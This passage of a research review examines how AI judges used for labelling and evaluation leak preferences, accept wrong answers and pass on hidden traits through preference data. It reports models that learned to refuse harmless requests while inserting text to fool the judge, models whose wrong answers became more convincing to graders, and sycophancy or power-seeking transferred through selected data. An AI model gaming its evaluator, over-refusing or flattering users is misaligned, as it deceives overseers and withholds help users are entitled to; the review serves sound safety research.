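| Gemini 1.5 | 36.8% | 63.2% |

Each judge prefers its own student. GPT-4o's student has an average win rate of 45.95% across the two judges, and GPT-4o's own figure is 9.15 points higher, or 19.9% of the average. Gemini's student averages 54.05%, and Gemini's figure is again 9.15 points higher, or 16.9% of the average. The leakage score is the mean of 19.9% and 16.9%, which is 18.4%. In general,

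$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii} - \bar{W}_i}{\bar{W}_i} + \frac{W_{jj} - \bar{W}_j}{\bar{W}_j}\right)$$

where *W_ii* is the win rate that judge *i* gives its own student and *W̄_i* is that student's average over the two judges. If the students are about equally good and ties are impossible, the score is close to the plain difference between the judges' verdicts, here 55.1 − 36.8 = 18.3 points.

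The score measures disagreement between judges, so it can't show which judge is responsible for it. It would also be near zero for two judges with the same preferences, even if both were wrong. Li and colleagues therefore had three people compare the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Measured against these human verdicts, Gemini was the most biased towards its own students and Llama the least.

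### How much leakage the study found

The table gives leakage scores averaged over the two benchmarks. Li and colleagues added Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a later test.

| Generators and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini and Claude | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude | 10.4% | 11.7% |
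| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama and Claude | −3.5% | 0.9% |

Leakage is clear in all three pairs that include Gemini but almost absent in two of the three that don't. It seems to depend heavily on which models are paired, perhaps because some write in a more distinctive style.

The researchers ran their other tests on the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. When a student wrote the training answers for a second student, the original teachers still favoured the students descended from them, with scores of 19.3% and 22.3% in two versions of the test, so the style they preferred had evidently survived two rounds of copying. Replacing the judges with close relatives, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, reduced the score from 23.6% to 8.9%, and replacing them with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro reduced it to 2.8%. *Who Judges Matters* reports that judges from four open-weight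 families also favoured their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

Developers often mix one model's text with other data, so Li and colleagues also tested training sets in which only 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the answers came from the generator. The rest came either from people or from a variety of other models. Leakage rose with the generator's share, and there was no threshold below which it disappeared.

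The training method made a large difference. The score was 23.6% with supervised fine-tuning, 5.2% with DPO, and −2.7% when the student was only shown four example answers in its prompt.

The judges favoured their own students' answers, but did no better than chance when Li and colleagues asked them to identify those answers. The answers did carry recognisable traces, since a small trained classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was also weaker on mathematics than on writing, where judging depends more on taste.

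### When the same judge labels the training data

Most of these results concern evaluation, but a judge would probably show the same favouritism when labelling preference pairs, since the task is the same. If a developer built pairs from the answers of the two Mistral students in the worked example, GPT-4o and Gemini would disagree about at least 18% of the labels. In log-odds, GPT-4o's labels would favour its student's style by 0.20, and Gemini's would disfavour that style by 0.54. A target model would therefore learn to adopt the style from GPT-4o's labels and to avoid it from Gemini's. The risk should be smaller when the target model writes both answers, as in LLM-jp's pipeline, because the judge is then equally related to both.

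The DPO result is a small, direct test of using the same model to label training data and judge the resulting student. The students first trained on human-written examples. GPT-4o and Gemini then each labelled pairs of answers, and each later judged the student trained on its labels. The score of 5.2% suggests that labels transfer less of a judge's preferences than whole answers do, presumably because a label can only choose between existing texts. But the score is weak evidence of any leakage, because it comes from one pair of judges, and rewording the judges' instructions changed the fine-tuned students' Arena-Hard scores by 3 to 10 points.

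Longer training can produce a much larger effect. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, the model that LLM-jp used as its judge, to score answers from Ai2's Tülu 3 data. They trained smaller Qwen judges on these scores, used those judges to train other models by reinforcement learning, and had gpt-oss-120b grade the results. When the Qwen judges had learned only to give a score, they gave the trained models nearly full marks while the marks from gpt-oss-120b fell, so its grades revealed the problem even though the judges had been trained on its scores.

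When the Qwen judges had also learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, the marks that model gave rose as well. The researchers then read 100 answers from one of the trained models, based on Llama 3.1 8B. It refused harmless requests, such as one for an essay on good habits, and added text that misled the judge into approving the refusal. The same tactic worked on GPT-4.1, which had not labelled the data. On a creative-writing test, GPT-4.1 preferred this model to Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. A developer who looked only at the scores would have missed this extreme over-refusal.

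### A judge without an answer key

Liu and colleagues had to read the answers to find the failure, but Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, on which a program can count failures. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each training problem and then judged them without seeing the correct answer. Zhou paired an accepted answer with a rejected one and used DPO to train the model to prefer the accepted answer. The required format left the model little room for working, which kept its accuracy low and gave the judge many wrong answers to assess.

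A program compared the final answers to 1,319 test problems with the official solutions, which Zhou never showed to the judge or used in training. Over three runs, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to an average of 93.8%, while the share that were correct went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

The gap between the judge's approval rate and the true accuracy follows from the judge's two kinds of error:

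$$\text{gap} = (1 - a)f - am$$

Here *a* is the share of answers that are correct, *f* the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and *m* the share of correct answers that it rejects. In one run, the judge ended up accepting about 91% of wrong answers and rejecting about 3.5% of correct ones. If 20% of 1,000 answers were correct, the judge would accept about 193 of the 200 correct answers and about 725 of the 800 wrong ones, giving a reported success rate of roughly 92%.

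The formula also shows that the gap cannot exceed 1 − *a*, so a model that is usually right can rarely mislead its judge. When Zhou let the model reason at length, it was about 84% accurate before training, and the gap after training was only 8.6 points. The effect does not always occur at low accuracy. With Gemma 3 12B as both model and judge, approval rose sharply in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two.

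A control run suggests that the judge's labels are the cause. When the official solutions determined the chosen answers, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the gap hardly changed.

Selecting answers can have a similar effect before any training. Zhou had a smaller Qwen model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and pick the one it rated best. Compared with taking a single program, this raised the model's approval rate from about 47% to 88%, but the share of programs that passed hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%. Many preference datasets choose the winning answer this way.

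### Why other judges missed the errors

The mathematical errors might have exploited a quirk of Qwen3-4B. Zhou therefore gave the same answers to judges that had not been used in the training. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers each judge accepted in the run with the smallest effect.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 65.1 | 90.6 |
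| Qwen3-14B | 56.9 | 76.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4 | 91.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama all accept | 43.8 | 55.2 |

The last row shows the strictest possible panel, in which any one judge can reject an answer. A majority vote, or an average of the scores with the same pass mark, would accept every answer that this panel accepts, so neither could have brought the figure below 55%.

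Zhou's explanation is that all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. Training makes wrong answers look more plausible, so every judge becomes more likely to accept them. If the three judges' errors had been independent, they would have unanimously accepted about 47% of the wrong answers instead of 55%. Using the panel's unanimous verdict as the training reward made the problem worse. The panel's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%, and a fourth judge outside the panel also accepted wrong answers more often.

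The more alike the judges' errors are, the less each extra judge adds. If every two judges' errors have a correlation of φ, then *k* judges carry about as much information as

$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi}$$

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports results that imply a φ of about 0.38 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Nine judges were then worth about 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. The best single judge matched or beat the whole panel on all three datasets.

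Choosing judges from different families helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the rate at which both accept one is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

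In one of their tests, which read the models' verdicts from their internal activations, the average correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. If two judges each accept 10% of false claims, choosing them from different families would reduce their joint error rate from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving each judge's error rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would reduce it to 2.0%. The measured joint error rates were 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them, and another way of reading the activations showed no benefit from using different families. Better judges may also share more of their remaining mistakes, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models make more similar errors.

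### Making the judge answer first

In Zhou's experiment, a judge told to solve the problem itself and to reject when unsure still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own solution first and could accept only a matching answer, it accepted 1.2%. A version that solved the problem without seeing the answer under review did equally well, and it still accepted 97% of correct answers.

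The judge in this test was still Qwen3-4B, the model whose errors it was checking, so a close relationship did not prevent a sound verdict. Zhou concludes that seeing a finished answer had been anchoring the judge. But more computation could explain part of the improvement. The ordinary judge had at most 256 tokens for its scores and explanation, while the judge that solved the problems got 93% of them right, which suggests that it had enough tokens to work through them.

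When the blind-solving judge labeled the training pairs, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. The model's accuracy did not improve, but its judge no longer overstated that accuracy. The method requires a judge that can solve the task. On the coding problems, the method reduced the gap from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge but slightly increased it for a 1.7-billion-parameter one. The method also requires a final answer that a program can compare, which most replies to harmful requests do not have.

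### One judge in the data, the model and the safety test

Neither *Preference Leakage* nor Zhou's study measured safety, but the same circularity can arise in safety training and testing. Suppose a judge recognises most harmful answers but classifies dangerous drug advice as harmless whenever the user claims to be a nurse. In the preference data, it marks the dangerous answers to such requests as chosen, so the target model learns to give them while refusing other harmful requests. If 20 of the 100 harmful requests in a safety test are of this kind, the true attack success rate is 20%, but the rate measured with the same judge is 0%. If the developer also used the judge to audit the dataset, it would repeat its mistake and approve every label.

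Some comparisons remain valid even when the judge helped train the models it grades. In *More is Less*, GPT-4o graded models trained on its own answers. Any leakage should have made those models look safer, but they still had some of the highest attack success rates, so leakage cannot explain the high rates.

Li and colleagues' results support choosing a test judge that has no link, even through an intermediate student model, to the model that wrote or labelled the training data. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (Nahhas, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies a strict version of this rule to ranking children's stories. Its test judge comes from a different model family and is not used to train or tune a model or to choose between versions of it. Zhou's results show that this precaution is not enough, because an unrelated judge can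 accept the same errors.

Human labels are a more independent check. Li and colleagues used comparisons that people had already labelled to test several ways of correcting GPT-4's bias towards its students. They measured the bias as the rate at which GPT-4 wrongly preferred the student minus the rate at which it wrongly preferred the other model. Warning GPT-4 about the bias left it at about 18 points, and paraphrasing the answers did not help either. Estimating the bias on similar examples and subtracting it reduced it to 7.3 points.

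In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), AI judges supplied both the training reward and the harm scores. To check the harm scores, three researchers rated 150 responses without seeing the judge's scores. The judge agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with one another (0.79 against 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement). But it tended to rate two kinds of response as less harmful than they did, so the researchers used it to measure changes in harm during training, not absolute levels.

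Zhou's hidden solutions also suggest testing against facts that no judge supplied. For safety, a developer can build test conversations from requests already known to be harmful or harmless. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this idea for training in *ShallowDefend*. Before replying, their model had to state whether it would comply or refuse, and a simple rule rewarded it when that decision matched the known type of conversation. They compared this with a reward from a harmfulness classifier, and used a different model, GPT-5 mini, to grade both results.

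The rule raised the average share of safe replies to multi-turn attacks from 59.9% to 90.4% for a Llama model and from 46.1% to 93.4% for a Qwen model. With the classifier's reward, the shares were 92.9% for Llama and 87.6% for Qwen. But the rule also raised over-refusal on XSTest, from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen. The rule checks only whether the model complies or refuses, so a developer would still need people to read a sample of the replies.

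## Unintended traits passed on through a judge's labels

Liu and colleagues read their model's answers and discovered that it refused harmless requests. Reading the training data helps much less in detecting a trait that a judge's labels pass on but that appears nowhere in the text.

Researchers call the underlying effect subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) reported that a "student" model came to prefer owls after training on lists of numbers from a "teacher" model that preferred owls. Misalignment, a tendency towards harmful behaviour, could spread in the same way through data that looked benign. The effect appeared only when teacher and student had started from the same base model. A likely reason is that the teacher's preference slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student with the same internal structure learns to imitate those numbers by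 changing in a similar direction, and that change also affects its answers about owls.

Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that it has appeared in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and small Qwen and Gemma models, but its title attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting only a small set of added weights. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* reports the effect with every size of LoRA tested and also with full training, which needed far more data. *Measuring Subliminal Trait Transfer with Confusion Matrices* calls the effect fragile and unexplained, and warns of selection bias, which can arise when researchers study only traits known to transfer.

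### A biased choice between lists of numbers

In the original experiment, the teacher wrote the training text. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested a much narrower route, in which the model in training wrote all the text and a biased judge only chose between its answers. A preference label carries one bit of information about its source, compared with the hundreds that a written list can carry.

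The student and the judge were two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B. The student wrote five continuations of each list of numbers. The judge had an instruction saying that it loved cats, lions or pandas. The researchers measured how much this instruction changed the probability the judge assigned to each continuation, rather than having it write a verdict. The continuation whose probability rose most became the chosen answer, and the one whose probability rose least became the rejected answer.

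They then trained copies of the student with supervised fine-tuning (imitating the chosen lists), with DPO on the pairs, or with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. They repeated each method with the labels swapped, and trained a control on labels from a judge without the animal instruction. They then asked each model to pick its favourite animal from a list of five. The table shows how far each model's preference for the judge's animal moved relative to the control, most likely in percentage points of probability.

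| Judge's animal | Training | Original labels | Swapped labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Imitation | +0.90 | −0.32 | 1.22 |
| Cat | DPO | +5.47 | −7.87 | 13.34 |
| Cat | Imitation, then DPO | +2.13 | −4.44 | 6.57 |
| Lion | Imitation | +1.98 | −0.28 | 2.26 |
| Lion | DPO | +9.51 | −3.73 | 13.24 |
| Lion | Imitation, then DPO | +8.01 | −4.12 | 12.13 |
| Panda | Imitation | +1.04 | −0.31 | 1.35 |
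| Panda | DPO | +0.29 | −1.07 | 1.36 |
| Panda | Imitation, then DPO | +4.47 | −0.01 | 4.48 |

The results in all nine rows move in the expected directions, but the size of the effect varies greatly. DPO had a strong effect for cats and lions and almost none for pandas. Magistrali and colleagues suspect that the labels carry a clearer signal when the judge already somewhat likes the animal. They chose these three animals because the judge showed a measurable preference for them before the experiment, so the results may overstate how often a random trait would transfer.

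The researchers also report that the effect can grow when the trained student writes new lists and the judge labels those too. The gap for lions rose from 2.3 to 3.7 with imitation. But with DPO, the gap shrank for all three animals, falling from 13.3 to 8.2 for cats.

Most AI judges reply in text, so the researchers also asked the judge to name whichever of two lists better reflected its "inner preferences", then trained students on these choices with DPO. If the trait had transferred, the student trained on the original labels should have favoured the judge's animal more than the student trained on swapped labels on well over half of the 50 test questions. When the judge's bias came only from its instructions, this happened on 0% of the questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas, so the labels did not pass on the intended preference. When the judge had also been trained to favour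 the animal, the figure was 84% for lions and 62% for pandas, the latter slightly above chance, but still only 2% for cats.

The 0% result for cats is also a reason for caution about the positive results. All 50 questions compare the same two trained models, so a chance difference between the two training runs could push nearly every answer the same way. The published margins of error reflect only the number of questions, so the main experiment's 96% for lions with DPO is weaker evidence than it appears.

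Some real labels come from probabilities. The Llama teachers that relabelled HH-RLHF appear to have picked the answer to which they assigned a higher probability. But the judges behind UltraFeedback and LLM-jp's data wrote out ratings, and this experiment gives little reason to think that an instruction alone would make such a judge pass on a hidden trait.

### From a judge's scores to a student's preference

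In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested many more conditions and repeated each at least eight times. They used GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method. The student writes eight answers to a prompt, a judge scores them, and training makes the answers with above-average scores more likely.

The students were a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 1.7 billion. They wrote only lists of numbers or invented words. The judge was a copy of the student that had been instructed or fine-tuned to favour one animal. It scored each list by the log-probability it gave to that list, rather than replying in text.

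Training changes a model in many ways that have nothing to do with animals. To remove those changes from the result, the researchers paired each run with another that started identically but had a judge with a different favourite. Let *B* be the log-probability the student gives to the name of the first judge's animal minus the log-probability it gives to the second's, averaged over 40 test items. The transfer score after 80 updates is

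$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Delta B_{\text{first judge}} - \Delta B_{\text{second judge}}\right]$$

where Δ*B* is the change in *B* during a run. The design had 48 conditions, but in two of them the student produced too few valid lists. Kim and Choi established transfer in 17 of the remaining 46, using a test that should let about one false positive through for every 20 positive results. In all 17, the student moved towards its own judge's animal. Six of them involved only numbers. Failure to detect an effect in the other conditions does not rule one out, since some had only eight pairs of runs.

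The effects were small. A transfer score of 0.035 means that the relative likelihood of the two names differs by a factor of about 1.07 between the paired runs. If the names were equally likely after one run, they would split roughly 51.7 to 48.3 after the other. The highest score in an established condition was 0.082, a factor of about 1.18.

A further experiment shows that the judge's preference caused the transfer. In two conditions, the researchers split the reward into the part on which the two judges agreed and the part on which they differed. Students trained on the shared part alone changed just as much overall, but the transfer disappeared.

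### The four stages

Kim and Choi divide the route from the judge's preference to the student's answers into four stages, any of which can fail.

The judge's favourite animal measurably affected its scores, an effect called emission, in 45 of the 46 conditions. Judges gave higher scores to invented words that shared letters with the animal's name, and the animal also affected whether they favoured larger or smaller numbers. Much of this seems to come from the animal's name appearing in the instructions, regardless of the attitude expressed towards it. When researchers repeated six conditions with new wording, the trait transferred in five if the judge was told that it loved the animal, in three if told that it hated the animal, and in two if told only that it had read about the animal. Whether warning a judge against flattery could have a similar side effect is untested.

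Absorption means that the judge's preference favours the particular lists that can move the student. For each list *c*, let *d*(*c*) be half the difference between the two judges' standardised scores, and let *k*(*c*) measure how closely learning to write that list is tied to preferring the first judge's animal. The transfer from the first update is roughly proportional to

$$\sum_c d(c)\,k(c)$$

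In the invented example below, the judges built on the student's own model disagree as strongly as those built on another model, but about different lists.

| List | Effect on the student, *k* | *d*, judges from the student's own model | *d*, judges from another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| B | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| C | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| D | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Sum of *d* × *k* | | 0.10 | 0 |

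Transfer occurs when these small pushes add up over training. They may not add up, because the student's lists change as it learns, and a list that once pushed it towards elephants may later push it the other way. Across 35 conditions, absorption before training correlated at 0.49 with the final transfer score, so it explained about a quarter of the variation.

A change in behaviour is one that shows up in the student's answers. A model can become slightly more likely to complete a test sentence with "sloth" and still not choose sloths when asked for its favourite animal. Kim and Choi sampled answers in 12 conditions and found a shift towards the judge's animal in two, each of less than 1 percentage point on their measure. Given the number of tests, these shifts could be due to chance, and in one of the two conditions they had not established transfer in the first place.

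### Judges from other models

Kim and Choi also replaced each judge with one from the other model family. The new judges' scores still reflected their favourite animals in 45 of 46 conditions, but the researchers detected no transfer in any of them. They also detected none when they tested 8-billion-parameter judges from both families in eight conditions where transfer had occurred. On the same lists, the score differences between these other judges correlated at most 0.12 with those between the student's own judges. The problem therefore looks much like the right-hand column of the example.

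This is reassuring for ordinary training, where the judge is usually larger than the target model and often comes from another developer. It also suggests that trait transfer requires a closer relationship between models than preference leakage does, since preference leakage extended to other models in the judge's family.

### Rude, harsh and persuasive judges

A preference for sloths is harmless, so Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges told that they loved being rude, harsh or persuasive. The paired judges were told that they loved being polite, gentle or neutral. The students still wrote only lists of words or numbers, and a rule excluded these adjectives. The experiment had 12 conditions, each with 40 pairs of runs.

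Transfer appeared at some point during training in seven conditions and remained at the end in six. In four of those six, the student had moved towards the trait its judge favoured. In the other two, it had moved away. For example, a student trained with a rude judge was less likely to describe itself as rude than one trained with a polite judge. The clearest result came from the Qwen student that wrote invented words, whose description of its own manner shifted towards harshness within 16 updates and stayed there.

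Kim and Choi regard this as a safety risk in standard reinforcement learning, but the measured effects were small. In three conditions, all with Qwen, the choices implied by the student's probabilities moved in the judge's direction, by at most 1 percentage point. The tests covered only how the student described itself, through questions about its style and sentences beginning "I am", and not whether it became ruder to users.

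The four stages could still help a developer screen judges before training. The three conditions with the weakest absorption showed no transfer, and the other nine began to move in the predicted direction. But two of those nine reversed during training and ended up moving away from the judge's trait, so the check predicts the start of training better than its outcome.

### A hidden lean in ordinary preference pairs

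In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden effects in ordinary preference pairs, which are more realistic training data for an assistant than lists of invented words. They only chose which existing pairs to keep, without writing new answers or changing labels.

The pairs were chosen using a score that measures how much an instruction, such as one to flatter the user, strengthens a model's preference for the chosen answer over the rejected one. In most pairs, the instruction affects the probability of both answers almost equally. In some, it slightly strengthens the preference for the chosen answer, perhaps because that answer has a warmer opening, or for no reason that a reader could name. Training on a pair with a positive score pushes a model slightly in the direction that the instruction would have pushed it.

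Aden-Ali and colleagues explain the effect with an approximation that earlier research supports. It represents instructions and answers as vectors with about 10,000 dimensions, and an answer's log-probability under an instruction is close to the dot product of the two. Let *v* be the change that the instruction makes, and *u_i* the chosen answer's vector minus the rejected answer's in pair *i*. The score of that pair is then about ⟨*v*, *u_i*⟩, and training on *n* pairs pushes the model along *v* by an amount that depends on

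$$\Big\langle v, \sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i \Big\rangle = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \langle v, u_i \rangle$$

Tiny leans in individual pairs can add up to a large total. Suppose each pair leans towards flattery by 0.05 units on average, and scores vary randomly around that average by about 1 unit. Nobody could detect the lean in a single pair, even with a perfect measuring instrument. Over 10,000 pairs, the leans add up to 500 units, while the random variation mostly cancels out, leaving only about 100.

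Reviewers are therefore unlikely to find such a trait by reading the pairs one by one. They may be right to approve every pair, since the chosen answer can be the better one each time. An AI reviewer that sees a few pairs at once has the same difficulty.

The experiments used Tülu 2.5, a collection of preference data for training general assistants. The team removed pairs directly related to the target behaviour (Shetty, 2026, *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*). If the target was a fondness for an animal, they removed every pair that mentioned the animal, and if it was a foreign language, they kept only pairs in English. After training on the selected pairs, models brought up the animal in unrelated answers, replied in the foreign language, or gave more power-hungry answers. One model, asked about household budgeting, compared an unexpected bill to an elephant trampling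 a garden.

These effects carried over to models with different architectures, unlike those in Kim and Choi's experiment. The proposed explanation is that different models represent prompts and answers in similar ways, so a pair that leans towards flattery for one model tends to do so for another. This may be much less true of meaningless lists of words or numbers. Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, suggest that the training amplifies tendencies the model already has rather than teaching it something new.

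The effect has been replicated. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* found the effect with owls in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) selected pairs for sycophancy or misalignment and trained five models on them. Both traits increased compared with training on random pairs, including in models unrelated to the one that selected the pairs.

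In all these experiments, someone chose the pairs with a particular trait in mind. An ordinary filter could conceivably select for a trait by accident. If a reward model scores flattering answers slightly higher, a developer who keeps only the pairs with the widest reward gaps will keep more pairs in which the chosen answer is the more flattering one. The effect would probably be weaker, because the filter would not select for flattery directly.

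### An unplanned case in Olmo 3

The best evidence that this can happen by accident comes from Olmo 3, whose smaller model became much more likely to give up a correct answer when a user objected. In that case, the tendency came from which models wrote the answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of teachers, where one teacher wrote the chosen answers and the other wrote the rejected ones. The ratio of the first teacher's sycophancy to the second's explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy.

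This was not visible in the text. An AI judge rated 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected answers as agreeing with the user's view, so a reviewer looking for excessive agreement would have found slightly more of it among the rejected answers. When exactly one answer in a pair accepted a false claim by the user, that answer was chosen only 10.6% of the time.

The researchers also applied Aden-Ali and colleagues' score to the Olmo 3 pairs written by two Qwen models. With the best settings they found, the 25,000 pairs with the highest sycophancy scores made a model less than 3 percentage points more sycophantic than 25,000 random pairs did. The same method worked on Tülu 2.5. It probably had little effect on Olmo 3 because nearly all the pairs already leaned toward sycophancy, which would also explain why removing the worst ones did not help. It took about 75,000 random pairs to produce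 the full increase.

Six other ways of training on preference pairs raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO did. Imitating the chosen answers raised it less than half as much, which suggests that the model learns mainly from the contrast between the two teachers.

### Recovering the trait with SALVE

If the trait is visible only in the dataset as a whole, an audit has to examine the whole dataset. Hu and colleagues developed SALVE to do this. It searches for an instruction that would have nearly the same effect as training on the data.

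SALVE leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It first learns a "soft prompt", a series of vectors that replace a written instruction and make the model fit the data as well as possible. People can't read these vectors, so SALVE prompts the model to describe them in words. The first description is often generic, such as "You are a helpful assistant". SALVE therefore builds the description one sentence at a time, testing many candidates for each sentence and keeping those that best fit the data.

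Hu and colleagues first tested SALVE on lists of numbers from a model told to love a particular animal. The recovered instruction named the animal in 18 of 20 runs. An earlier method that also asks a model to describe a soft prompt succeeded in 17 of 20 runs, while seven methods that search for text in other ways never identified the animal.

For preference data, the researchers ran SALVE three times on each of five models, using the pairs they had selected for sycophancy or misalignment. Claude Sonnet 5 read each recovered instruction and made five guesses about how training on the data would change a model. In a separate step, Claude Sonnet 5 decided whether any guess matched the hidden trait. The score is the share of ten such attempts that succeeded. The table gives the scores for sycophancy, with random pairs from the same collection as a control.

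| Model | Selected pairs, three runs | Random pairs, three runs |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 1.0, 0.0, 0.9 | 0.0, 0.1, 0.0 |
| Rnj-1 | 0.6, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.4 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9, 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 |

The average was 0.62 for the selected pairs and 0.03 for the random ones. Every model had at least one run that scored 0.8 or higher, but single runs were unreliable. One of the OLMo-2-1B runs that scored zero produced an instruction to be mean, almost the opposite of sycophancy.

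The 0.4 in the control column came from a run in which SALVE returned no text. Sycophancy is a well-known failing of language models, so an auditor with five guesses may name it without any evidence. A moderate score for sycophancy therefore means little. Misalignment does not seem to have this problem, since all 15 control runs scored zero for it. On the pairs selected for misalignment, the three Qwen runs scored 1.0, 0.8 and 0.8, but two of the Llama runs scored 0.0 and 0.3.

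A developer who did not know the hidden trait would get up to 15 guesses from three runs, most of them wrong, but that is still a short list of behaviours to test for. SALVE can also find a trait in data that has not changed the student's behaviour. With number lists, it often recovered the animal even when ordinary training on the same lists had little effect.

SALVE works less well when the teacher's preference doesn't come from a written instruction. When Hu and colleagues created the preference by altering the teacher's internal activations, SALVE named the animal in only 22 of 108 runs. In another 36, one of its candidate descriptions named the animal, but it selected another that fitted the data better. This matters because accidental traits are unlikely to come from an instruction. Hu and colleagues tested only datasets built to contain a hidden trait, and have not yet tried SALVE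 on a case like Olmo 3.

### How much this matters for safety

The evidence that a judge's labels or scores alone can pass on a hidden trait comes from models with 1 to 7 billion parameters that learned from meaningless lists. Judges that replied in text passed on a trait inconsistently at best, judges from other model families had no detectable effect, and the clearest measured changes rarely appeared in the student's sampled answers. A judge that openly marks harmful answers as chosen is a much larger danger. None of these studies tested whether a trained model complied with more harmful requests.

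Experiments on small models could underestimate the risk, however. Magistrali and colleagues think their effect was weak partly because their model was small, since subliminal learning from a teacher's text had been more reliable in GPT-4.1. Sampled answers can also hide a trait that is already developing. In one run in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, a model trained on number lists almost never named cats for the first thousand updates, although the probability it gave to "cat" was rising steadily. Common sampling settings exclude improbable words, so the trait then seemed to appear all at once. Recording probabilities as well as answers would have revealed it earlier.

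Selection effects in ordinary text are more worrying because they persist when the model changes and can alter the answers users get. Choosing a judge from another model family would not have prevented the rise in sycophancy in Olmo 3, because no judge had labelled the pairs most responsible for it.

A more direct check is to train two copies of a model on the same pairs, one with the original labels and one with the labels reversed. If a trait strengthens in one copy and weakens in the other, it probably comes from the contrast between chosen and rejected answers. Repeating the comparison would help rule out chance differences between runs. The method requires extra training, and a developer must still know which traits to measure, but it works even when every pair looks harmless.

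## Three ways to read what a preference dataset rewards

Several audit methods can help a developer decide which traits to test for by summarising a dataset, or a reward model trained on it, in short, readable descriptions. Unlike the hidden traits in number lists, most of what these methods find could be seen by reading the right pairs, but few developers can read 100,000 pairs.

### Features that separate two answers

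*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced WIMHF, a method that uses a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns to rebuild its input from a list of numbers, called features, only a few of which can be active at once. Because of this limit, each feature tends to capture one recurring pattern, which a person can then try to name.

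WIMHF first converts each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's. The autoencoder learns 32 features from these differences, and about four are active for a typical pair. A feature's value is positive if the pattern it represents is stronger in answer A and negative if it is stronger in answer B.

GPT-5 then reads five pairs with large values of a feature and describes what separates the answers, such as the use of emojis. It does this five times with different samples. For each description, a smaller model reads 300 other pairs and marks which answer fits the description better. Movva and colleagues keep the best description if its marks correlate reliably with the feature's values.

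The preference labels enter only in the last step, a regression that estimates

$$\Pr(\text{A chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

Here *z_j* is the value of feature *j*, ℓ is the difference in length between the answers, and α, β_j and γ are fitted to the data. Including length stops a feature from getting credit merely because it occurs in longer answers. The researchers report each feature's effect as a change in win rate. An effect of −31 points means that an answer with more of the feature than an equally long rival would win about 34.5% of the time and lose 65.5%.

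The features only partly explain the labels. On average, predictions based on them achieve about two-thirds of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. The share is 93% for LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) but only 30% for HH-RLHF, so most of what guided the raters in that safety-related dataset remains unexplained. In another dataset, where raters had explained their choices, at least one of a pair's four active features matched the explanation 60% of the time, compared with 33% for four inactive features picked at random.

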